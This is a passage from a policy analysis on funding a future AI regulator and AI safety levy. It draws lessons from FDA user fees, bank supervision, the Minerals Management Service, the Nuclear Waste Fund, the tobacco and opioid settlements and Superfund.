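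Companies can also bargain when a fee law comes up for renewal. Stigler's theory predicts that the terms will move towards what the payers want, especially if nobody else takes part in the negotiations.

Payers also tend to ask for quick decisions in return for their money, and legislatures often respond with deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains why that could lower the quality of decisions. A missed deadline is visible at once and may quickly lead to a funding cut, while the harm from a hasty approval appears years later, if at all. An agency facing a deadline is therefore likely to make many decisions just before it, and to make them less well.

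Grants raise a different problem, because the regulator gives out the money. In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a regulator that hides what it knows about a company in return for a reward. Researchers could similarly keep quiet about a regulator's mistakes so that it continues to fund them. If so, grant holders would criticise it less than other experts do, though silence is hard to measure. The argument can also be misused. In 2017 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held the agency's grants from its advisory committees, saying they were not independent. The rule removed university researchers but not people who worked for industry, and courts overturned it in 2020.

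A regulator can fail without being captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count a failure as capture only if the industry's own efforts moved policy away from the public interest.

### How drug companies negotiate their fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Fees now provide almost none of the funding for some FDA programmes and all of it for others, according to budget figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

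| FDA programme | Budget, fiscal 2026 | Share from fees | Growth in fees since fiscal 2021 | How Congress renews the main fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $1,185 million | 1% | $2 million | No renewal needed |
| Human drugs | $2,498 million | 73% | 39% | Every five years, after talks with industry |
| Medical devices | $914 million | 50% | 109% | Every five years, after talks with industry |
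| Tobacco | $688 million | 100% | 1% | No renewal needed |

Fees pay for 4,927 of the 6,929 full-time posts in FDA's human drugs programme, according to the agency's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. The law that allows the prescription drug fees expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency could draw on its reserves, which at the end of fiscal 2025 were enough for about 11.5 weeks, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

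Renewal of the fees starts long before the deadline. The FDA opened the current round with a public meeting in July 2025, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, and then negotiated with the industry's trade associations. These negotiations produce a "commitment letter" in which the agency promises to meet goals such as reviewing applications within a set time. The health department and the White House budget office clear the letter, the public comments on it, and Congress passes a law to continue the fees.

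The industry is much more involved in the fee negotiations than anybody else. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups got seven consultations, one for each month of talks. The last was a half-hour online meeting to confirm that the negotiations were over, according to FDA (2026). At an earlier consultation, FDA staff told the groups that they would not disclose some details during the talks. The consumer organisation Public Citizen had asked for "full and equal participation" for groups like itself.

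Including other groups in the talks might not be enough to balance the industry's influence. *Drug Money*, a report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that drug companies often funded the patient groups that the FDA consulted in an earlier round of talks.

It is harder to establish what the companies get for their effort. In the latest talks, the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million fee cut for companies that run such trials in the United States. By August, the proposal was to halve the fee for applications that included data from an early US trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

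That clearly benefits the companies financially, but it doesn't weaken the test a drug has to pass. Under other parts of the draft letter, companies would pay a new fee when they seek wider uses for some rare-disease drugs, and the FDA could extend a review once, by three months, if inspectors found problems at a factory. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that fees do not change any safety standard, and the letter is consistent with that as far as formal standards go.

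The design of the fee also gives the FDA little reason to favour any one applicant. A company pays when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug. It then owes a yearly fee for each approved product, which was about $404,000 in fiscal 2025. The agency sets this fee by fixing its total income target first and dividing most of it among the products, so one more approval mainly lowers the next year's bill for everybody else. With 2,781 products subject to the fee, a company with 100 of them would supply less than 4% of the yearly fees.

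The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites the FDA as a warning for a future AI regulator. It says applicants receive reports on the work of reviewers paid from their own fees, which gives the industry leverage. This overstates the link to individual companies, because the FDA pools the fees. The institute's argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, which negotiates the agency's goals and then receives regular reports on whether the agency has met them.

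Tobacco companies pay for the whole tobacco programme, but they can't bargain over the fee as drug companies do, because Congress fixed the total in law and the fee never expires. The drawback of this independence is that the fee has barely grown in five years, while prices and salaries have risen and the negotiated drug fees have grown by 39%.

Fees can also draw tax money towards the work that fee payers care about. The FDA can collect fees only if it spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews, a rule meant to stop Congress from replacing that money with fees. In 2025 agency sources told the trade publication Pink Sheet that a House spending bill might force the agency to cut other work to reach the minimum (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*).

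### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Companies mainly wanted the fees to speed up drug reviews, and they did. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA promised to decide 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six.

In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the FDA's review deadlines made drugs less safe. They compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, including much earlier in the review, and checked which later had serious safety problems. This comparison separates the effect of a last-minute rush from the effect of speed in general.

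FDA officials replied that the data contained errors, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five severe warnings but accused the agency of missing many more. The gap was smaller after the correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

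Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so disputes over a few drugs can change the rates substantially. If four of the 13 did not belong in the first group, the rate near the deadline would fall from 15% to about 10%.

The later article by Carpenter and colleagues covered more years and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because hurried reviewers neglect the last stages of the work, when they settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question using data they considered clean and added other factors that could explain the difference. They found the link between deadlines and safety problems "neither robust nor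 statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, so neither side of this argument is neutral.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern where there was no formal deadline. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in America and the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths. The best explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

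Many of those regulators also charge fees, but fees can't explain why approvals rise in December, because they aren't due then and the FDA's budget year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues also warn that hasty approval isn't always bad for patients, because a normally overcautious regulator may be keeping useful drugs from them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee law had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

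The drug studies are therefore disputed evidence about the effects of haste. Congress attached the deadlines to the fees, but it could have imposed them on a tax-funded agency, which would have had fewer reviewers to meet them. The fees paid for more staff, which should have reduced the rush.

### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) came much closer to what critics of fees fear. Congress created it in 1989 to supervise thrifts, banks that specialise in home loans. The thrifts funded it through assessments based on their size. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Without that money, the office might have had to lay off about one employee in seven or eight.

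American banks can choose between several types of licence, each with its own supervisor. Washington Mutual, a thrift that paid fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), could have applied to become a national bank and paid the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency instead, without losing customers. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, made the opposite move in March 2007 and began paying fees to the OTS. Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns had warned in 1974 that this system encouraged "competition in laxity".

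Senate investigators found that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, many of them in how the bank made and checked its home loans. The examiners' superiors accepted the bank's promises to improve and kept its overall rating at the second-best of five grades until early 2008. The OTS director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

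The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, wanted to give Washington Mutual a lower rating, but the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) resisted and restricted the FDIC's access to the bank's records. The industry funded both agencies, but only the OTS stood to lose income by being strict, because the bank could move to another supervisor. The FDIC would have collected insurance premiums from Washington Mutual under any supervisor, and a failure could have cost its insurance fund billions.

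One bank's failure can't prove that fees caused the leniency. OTS leaders believed in light regulation, they had cut staff earlier in the decade, and rising house prices hid bad loans for years. The Comptroller's office was also funded by assessments, and some of its large banks needed rescuing, but so did banks under the Federal Reserve, which earns its own income and doesn't need fees.

Broader evidence gives the fee explanation some support. In a working paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, the economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela compared banks on either side of points where the rate in bank supervisors' fee schedules changes abruptly. These banks are much alike apart from what they pay. The economists found that higher fees led to more lenient supervision.

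*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, used another natural experiment. Many state-licensed banks alternate between a state examiner, whose department usually depends on their fees, and a federal one, who doesn't charge them for the examination. The federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state examiners did. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this mainly to the states' concern for local economies, and partly to the state departments' smaller resources. The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

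Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2011 and gave most of its work to the Comptroller's office. Congress removed the rival federal supervisor but kept the fees, so it evidently saw banks' ability to choose their regulator as the bigger problem.

### The agency that leased the seabed and inspected the rigs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and inspected their rigs. It brought in billions of dollars a year, making it one of the largest sources of federal revenue other than taxes. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

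The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded in 2011 that the agency's leaders had put revenue ahead of safety for most of its existence. Politicians of both parties wanted the income, which grew as companies drilled in deeper and more dangerous water. Spending on oversight did not keep up. A separate Interior Department review found that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

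The Minerals Management Service (MMS) passed most of the money it collected from industry to the Treasury and the states, although it is often described as a regulator funded by industry. Rents on leases covered part of its budget, and Congress decided how much it could spend. The conflict arose because the same agency had to earn money from drilling and restrain it. A government that owned shares in AI companies would have the same conflict, but one that charged them a modest licence fee mostly would not.

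Weak rules and hurried reviews also contributed to the disaster. Before the explosion, the rig's crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed, and federal rules neither required that test nor explained how to do it. The law also gave the MMS only 30 days to decide on a company's exploration plan, a deadline unrelated to fees.

Some inspectors were also too close to the companies. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that staff at an office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and reported no violations. Better pay and a waiting period before inspectors could join the industry might have prevented this, but a different source of funding would not have.

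Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's division in May 2010. Its work went to three bodies:

- the Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which collects the money;
- the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing;
- the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which took over inspections.

The revenue office separated that October, and the two bureaus followed a year later. Inspectors no longer shared a director with the people responsible for revenue, but all three bodies still answered to the same cabinet secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made little progress on long-standing problems with its investigations and enforcement.

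The presidential commission had also recommended that the oil industry pay for its own regulation through fees. It believed that safety inspectors had suffered because they had to compete for tax money every year, and that fees would be more reliable.

### Regulators that live on taxes

Tax funding doesn't stop a regulator from giving in to the companies it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets most of its money from taxes on air travel and from the general budget, and it doesn't depend on fees from Boeing. It still let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

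Boeing had influence over the FAA partly because it understood the aircraft far better than the agency did, and Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate. AI developers have a similar advantage in knowledge over any regulator, regardless of who pays the regulator's staff.

Legislatures can also underfund an agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is funded by taxes, had almost 1,000 employees in 1980 and about 400 in 2007, when American companies recalled millions of toys, many coated with lead paint. Newspapers found that it had one full-time toy tester. A toy company that wanted weak oversight did not need to threaten to withhold a fee, because Congress had already cut the agency's staff.

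A tax-funded regulator also depends on whoever is in power, as CAISI's experience in 2026 illustrates. The choice between fees and taxes therefore determines whether the regulator must please the industry or politicians. Taxes remove AI developers' direct hold over the money, but developers can still lobby the politicians who control the budget.

### Which pressures would be stronger in AI

An AI regulator would depend on far fewer payers than the FDA or even the OTS. The rough figures used earlier assume that OpenAI has half of the industry's revenue. If the regulator charged developers in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would therefore pay half the bill, more than three times Washington Mutual's share. If the charge were a fixed percentage of revenue, the regulator's staff would also have a direct interest in OpenAI's growth. New York's pro rata method would largely remove that interest.

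A company that pays a large share of a regulator's budget has much less power over the regulator if it can't leave. Washington Mutual could change supervisors and keep its customers, but a developer could escape a federal AI regulator only by giving up the American market. A threat to leave would work better against a single state, and better still against a voluntary industry body.

Private auditors would be the most exposed to industry influence, because a developer that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as a bank that chooses its examiner. Assigning auditors to developers, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would remove that choice.

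AI companies would also find it easier than drug companies to bargain over renewals, because four or five developers can agree on a position much faster than an industry of hundreds. A legislature can avoid most of this bargaining by passing a fee that doesn't expire. The tobacco programme shows that the fee should also be able to rise with costs. New York's assessments meet both conditions, since the law sets no renewal date for them and they cover whatever the office costs.

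AI regulators are likely to face much more pressure for speed than drug regulators, however they are funded. If a new model leads the market for six months, a one-month review uses up a sixth of that time, compared with less than 1% for a drug with 12 years of protected sales. Developers that paid for reviews would want a guaranteed deadline in return, and testers would have to meet it using methods far less settled than clinical trials.

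A law could reduce the danger by letting the regulator pause its deadline when a test produces a worrying result. It could also adapt an idea from Cohen and colleagues, who suggest holding some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review before they go on sale.

Control over grants is the least studied of the four pressures, but it may be the most serious for AI. Few organisations other than the developers pay for independent safety research. A regulator that gave out $100 million a year would become one of the largest funders in the field, and the experts best able to find faults in its tests would be applying to it for money. This would also be true if taxes funded the regulator, so the case for moving grants to another body holds whether or not developers pay fees.

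## Whether earmarked money reaches its purpose

A law can reserve a levy for AI safety without ensuring that anyone spends the money on it. The United States has run large earmarked funds for decades, with mixed results. The Nuclear Waste Fund holds $51 billion, but the country still has no permanent site for its spent nuclear fuel. States have received more than $200 billion from a settlement with tobacco companies and spent little of it on preventing smoking. An independent foundation created by the same settlement did much better with less than 1% as much money.

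### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Under a 1982 law, the federal government promised that by 31 January 1998 it would start removing used fuel from nuclear power stations for burial. Power companies would pay 0.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity and pass the charge on to their customers. A household that used 10,000 kWh of nuclear power a year would pay about $10. The Treasury would hold the money in a separate fund, and the Department of Energy would spend it on an underground repository.

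The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the totals from 1983 to September 2025.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received from nuclear power companies | $21.8 billion |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | $37.3 billion |
| Received from the government for military waste | $3.8 billion |
| Spent on the first repository, mainly at Yucca Mountain | $7.5 billion |
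| Spent on other work | $4.0 billion |
| Balance | $51.4 billion |

The Nuclear Waste Fund now earns about $1.9 billion a year, mostly in interest, which is more than twice what the fee used to raise. Congress lets the Department of Energy spend very little of it. The department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists an appropriation of $12 million from the fund in each of the last two fiscal years, or 0.6% of one year's earnings.

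The main obstacle was political. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada despite the state's objections, and the Obama administration announced in 2010 that it would abandon the site. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces a congressional hearing memo, says the reasons for abandoning it were not technical. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's review found that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect the public for a million years. Congress has not paid for the rest of the licensing process.

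Federal budget rules also discouraged spending. David Bearden, a specialist at Congress's research service, explained them to a House committee (Bearden (2015), in *Testimony of David M. Bearden*). When power companies paid $750 million in fees, the budget counted it as a reduction in that year's spending. If Congress spent the money ten years later, it could not count the old payment again. The $750 million would count as new spending, under the same limit as other programmes, so Congress might have to cut that amount elsewhere even though the fund had a large balance.

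Accurate bookkeeping did not get the money to its purpose either. The accounting firm KPMG approved the fund's latest financial statements, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025). KPMG found weak controls over access to the computer systems, but no missing money. An auditor checks whether the accounts are accurate, and they can be accurate even when almost nothing is being spent.

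The power companies and state utility regulators sued to stop the fee. In 2012 the judges ordered the energy secretary to work out whether it was too high or too low. The department replied that the fund might end up with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. Judge Laurence Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called the range "absolutely useless" and found it unfair to charge for a "hypothetical option". The court ordered the secretary to propose to Congress that the fee be cut to zero, and collection stopped in May 2014. The companies must still eventually pay for disposal, and the fee can return once the government has a lawful plan and a proper estimate of its cost.

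Taxpayers have been paying for the government's delay in collecting spent nuclear fuel. Power companies have sued the government for the cost of storing it, and Hill Heat puts the damages so far at $12.2 billion, with up to $44 billion still to come. The damages come from a permanent Treasury account that needs no yearly vote, although Congress must approve any spending to solve the problem.

In Finland, by contrast, nuclear companies are responsible for disposing of their own waste, and a state fund outside the ordinary budget holds money as security for work they have not yet done. The companies' jointly owned contractor, Posiva, has built a repository and began a trial run in 2024. But the American fund might have failed even under Finnish budget rules, because Nevada fought the Yucca Mountain repository for decades, while the municipality of Eurajoki agreed to host Finland's.

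### How states spent the tobacco money

In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The companies pay every year for as long as they sell cigarettes, and each company's share depends mainly on its sales. An inflation adjustment raises the total by at least 3% a year, while declines in smoking reduce it. Smokers bear much of the cost, since the two largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement.

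The states had received $208.4 billion by 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. They can spend this money on anything they like. The Government Accountability Office found that about 44% of the payments for fiscal 2004 went towards budget shortfalls. It also found that from 2000 to 2005, when states also had money from borrowing, health care took the largest share, at 30%, and budget shortfalls took 23%.

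A state that spent its payment on health care was arguably reimbursing itself rather than diverting the money, because the states had sued the tobacco companies partly to recover what smokers' illnesses cost them. But the states have not kept the promise to fund prevention. In fiscal 2026, they are spending $728.6 million on helping people quit smoking or never start, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 22% of the amount recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and only Maine meets the recommendation.

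States spend 3.4% of their tobacco revenue on prevention, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* divides that revenue of $21.7 billion into $14.7 billion of taxes and $7 billion of settlement money. Prevention spending equals about 10% of the settlement money alone, though taxes fund some of that spending.

State tobacco prevention budgets have also not kept up with inflation. States spent $749.7 million in fiscal 2002, slightly more than they do now, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since then, so today's budget buys little more than half of what the 2002 budget did.

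States with the same kind of income have funded prevention very differently. The amounts below come from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The ratio only compares prevention spending with income. It doesn't show how much of that income went to prevention, because states can also pay for prevention from other sources.

| State | Settlement payment, 2025 | Prevention spending, fiscal 2025 | Prevention per $100 received | Legal protection for prevention |
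|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | $58.9 million | $36.4 million | $62 | Endowment in the state constitution since 2000 |
| Florida | $328.0 million | $87.4 million | $27 | Minimum budget in the state constitution since 2006 |
| Kentucky | $100.4 million | $4.7 million | $5 | None |
| Ohio | $222.6 million | $7.8 million | $4 | Endowment until 2008, when the legislature took it |

Florida is the most informative case because its rules changed. It started a youth campaign against smoking in 1998 with a budget of about $70 million. Smoking among middle-school pupils fell from 18.5% to 11.1% in two years, but the legislature cut the programme to about $1 million a year by 2004. In 2006 voters amended the constitution to require yearly spending equal to 15% of the 2005 tobacco settlement payment, adjusted for inflation. The budget rose to more than $50 million within two years. Voters who pass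 such an amendment probably care more about smoking than most, but Florida's legislators had not restored the money until the amendment required it.

An ordinary law gives weaker protection. About half of the 46 states told GAO they had changed how they made decisions about their tobacco settlement money since fiscal 2001, most often by passing new legislation. Kentucky did earmark its settlement money, but half goes to farming and the rest to early childhood and health care, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

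The payments also gave states a financial interest in the companies they had sued. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next settlement payment, and attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the court for a smaller bond. States that relied on a share of AI companies' income could face similar pressure to protect a developer from a large lawsuit.

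### Borrowing against future payments

Many states and counties sold bonds backed by future tobacco payments, turning income meant to last for decades into money they could spend immediately. GAO found that these sales raised $11.1 billion over four years, and that the 12 states that had borrowed by fiscal 2003 put 66% of that year's proceeds towards budget shortfalls.

According to GAO, the debt took 24% of the states' payments and borrowing proceeds in fiscal 2005, and the states expected it to take 29% the next year.

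The riskiest bonds required no payments for decades while interest built up. At 8% a year, a debt of $1 grows to almost $22 in 40 years. Pacific Standard's *The Hidden Costs of Tobacco Debt* describes about $3 billion of such borrowing, on which state and local governments promised to repay $64 billion. In the most extreme cases, governments promised to repay 76 times what they borrowed, according to ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*.

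These deals relied on forecasts of how much Americans would smoke. When ProPublica investigated them in 2014, cigarette sales were falling 3% to 3.5% a year, nearly twice as fast as the deals assumed. A shortfall usually hurts investors more than taxpayers, because most of the bonds are backed only by the tobacco payments. But the government still loses its settlement income while the debt remains. Nassau County's tobacco corporation in New York had received $14.7 million by April 2026 but owed $44.2 million, according to Value the Markets' *Understanding the Impact of the Nassau County Tobacco Bond Default*.

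New York City was close to its legal debt limit, so it sold its tobacco settlement payments to a corporation that borrowed against them to fund the city's construction programme, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*. That may have been a sensible use of the money, but it had nothing to do with smoking. A legislature could do the same with an AI levy unless the law barred it from selling or pledging the future revenue.

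### The foundation outside the states' control

The 1998 settlement also created the American Legacy Foundation, renamed the Truth Initiative in 2015. The cigarette companies agreed to pay it $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 for public education. The total was about $1.7 billion, or 0.8% of what the states have received.

The money went directly to an independent nonprofit foundation, so legislatures didn't have to approve its budget and couldn't spend the money on roads. National associations of governors, attorneys general and state legislators chose six of its 11 directors, and those six chose the other five, who were mostly health experts. The companies had no seats, but they secured a clause that barred "vilification" of any person or company in the foundation's advertising. The tobacco company Lorillard accused the foundation of breaking this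 clause, and after a long dispute the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

Its "truth" campaign began in 2000 and told teenagers how cigarette companies had tried to manipulate them. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters, one for each American tobacco killed in a day.

The best-known evaluation is *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005). They used national school surveys of pupils aged about 13 to 18, from 1997 to 2002. Teenagers saw far more of the advertisements in some television markets than in others, so the researchers could test whether smoking fell faster where exposure was higher, after adjusting for cigarette prices and other differences.

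Smoking among these pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers attributed 22% of the fall to the campaign, which is about 1.6 percentage points, or 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002. A second study, by Farrelly and colleagues in 2009, followed the same young people over several years instead of surveying new pupils each time. It estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from starting to smoke by 2004.

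Neither study assigned the advertisements at random, so markets where more teenagers saw them could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. School surveys also miss dropouts, who smoke more. The foundation paid for the research, and two of the five people who wrote the 2005 article were its executives. Still, the evidence is much better than most public spending programmes have, because smoking fell more where exposure was greater and two different kinds of survey gave results in the same direction.

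The studies support a smaller claim than advocates sometimes make. Laroia and Slaiman, who want digital resilience funds modelled partly on the foundation, credit its campaign with helping to cut teenage smoking from nearly 23% in 2000 to less than 2% today. The 2005 study covered only an early part of that fall and attributed less than a quarter of that part to the campaign. Higher prices, smoking bans and, later, e-cigarettes also affected teenage smoking.

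The foundation was independent, but its income was not guaranteed. The largest payments would continue after 2003 only if the companies in the settlement kept at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Smaller rivals had already taken more than the remaining 0.95%, so the payments stopped. The foundation had invested part of its early income and could continue on a smaller budget.

Ohio had endowed its own foundation with settlement money, and in 2008 state leaders decided to take $230 million of it for a jobs programme. The foundation tried to save $190 million by transferring it to the American Legacy Foundation. Legislators quickly passed a law to stop the transfer, and the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the law in 2010. The court held that the state had never placed the money in an irrevocable trust, so a later legislature could use it for something else.

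### Superfund's lapsed taxes

Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up the most contaminated land in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes polluters pay where it can. For sites whose polluters have disappeared or gone bankrupt, Congress created a trust fund in 1980 and taxed crude oil and certain chemicals to fill it. By the early 1990s the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel, and large companies also paid 0.12% of their profits above $2 million. Together the taxes raised about $1.5 billion a year.

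The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not renew them. The fund drew on its savings until about 2003, while general taxation paid for a growing share of the programme and then almost all of it.

Clean-ups slowed as the budget shrank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that yearly appropriations had fallen from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the number of clean-up projects finished each year fell by 37%, and the number of sites where all construction was finished each year fell from 80 to 13.

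Part of the slowdown had a cause other than the lapse of the taxes. By 1999 the EPA had finished many of the easier sites and was left with larger, more complicated ones. Even while the taxes were in force, Congress decided each year how much the agency could spend. Bearden lists Superfund among the trust funds that worked like the Nuclear Waste Fund, so a full account would not have guaranteed that the EPA could spend the money. The lapse certainly moved the cost from industry to taxpayers, but its effect on the pace of the work is harder to separate from these other factors.

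Congress brought back the chemical taxes in July 2022 at twice the old rates, and they run until the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, with yearly increases for inflation and no expiry date. Congress also let the EPA spend the tax receipts without a yearly vote. The need for such a vote had kept money in the Nuclear Waste Fund from being spent.

Congress then cut Superfund's ordinary appropriation from about $1.28 billion in fiscal 2023 to $538 million in fiscal 2024, because it expected the taxes to make up the difference. The first $745 million of tax revenue therefore only replaced the money Congress had cut, as opponents of earmarking predict. Clean-ups could gain from any revenue above that amount, but the agency's budget now varied with sales of oil and chemicals.

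### The opioid settlements

State attorneys general had the tobacco settlement in mind when they negotiated with companies that made, distributed and sold opioid painkillers. The companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, most of it over 18 years or less. In the largest agreement, reached in 2021 with Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors, at least 85% of the money must be spent on dealing with the opioid crisis, and 70% must pay for future work rather than past costs. A national administrator passes the money to states and local governments.

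The agreement's list of approved uses is broad enough to leave room for dispute. It includes addiction treatment, training for doctors and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. In 2024 a Pennsylvania trust that oversees the state's share ruled that Philadelphia had broken the rules by spending money on home repairs, rent relief and small businesses in Kensington, a neighbourhood with a large open-air drug market. The city contested the decision, arguing that the drug trade had damaged the whole neighbourhood.

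Legislatures can also redirect the money within the rules. In 2025 New Jersey's lawmakers gave $45 million of the state's opioid money to four hospital systems, over the objections of the attorney general, who had helped win the money. The hospitals treat addiction, so the payment could fit the list of approved uses even if it mainly helped their general finances. The national agreement doesn't stop governments from using settlement money to replace what they already spend on treatment.

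The reporting rule is much weaker than the spending rule. The 2021 agreement requires governments to report only money spent on things other than the opioid crisis, so a government that reports nothing may have complied fully or may have failed to report other spending. In March 2023, KFF Health News and the researcher Christine Minhas found that only 12 states had promised detailed public accounts of all their spending.

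KFF Health News, Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof later investigated what governments did with the more than $6 billion in opioid settlement money they received in 2022 and 2023. Governments had spent or committed about a third and saved about a third, but the investigators could not trace the rest because many governments published nothing about it. The traceable spending went mostly to treatment and other approved uses, a better record than the tobacco settlement's. But governments that publish their spending are probably more careful with it than those that don't, so the untraced third may have been used less well.

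It is too early to tell whether the money has saved lives. American overdose deaths fell by about 27% in 2024, but changes in the drug supply and wider access to naloxone may explain much of the fall. Governments had also not yet spent most of the money they had received.

### What kept money on its purpose

These funds differ on four points that the drafters of an AI fund could control: who legally owns the money, whether the fund can pay it out without a yearly vote, whether the law lists what it may be spent on, and whether the public can see the accounts.

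| Fund | Legal owner | Paid out without a yearly vote | Binding list of uses | Public accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Fund | Federal government | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly unspent |
| Tobacco payments to states | States | Usually no | No | Varies by state | Mostly spent on other things |
| Truth Initiative | Independent nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spent on prevention |
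| Superfund taxes to 1995 | Federal government | No | Yes | Yes | Spent on clean-ups, at a pace Congress set |
| Superfund taxes since 2022 | Federal government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Available for clean-ups, but Congress cut other funding |
| Opioid settlements | States and local governments | Varies by state | Yes, for at least 85% | Patchy | Mostly approved uses where traceable |

A list of permitted uses can stop a government from spending earmarked money on something else, but it cannot make the government spend the money. The Nuclear Waste Fund had a strict list and audited accounts, but its money stayed in the Treasury. Automatic payment would have made that money easier to use, though the Department of Energy would still have needed a site for a waste repository. The Great American AI Act draft provides for automatic payment, but Superfund's experience suggests that it also needs a rule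 against cutting CAISI's ordinary budget to offset the new money.

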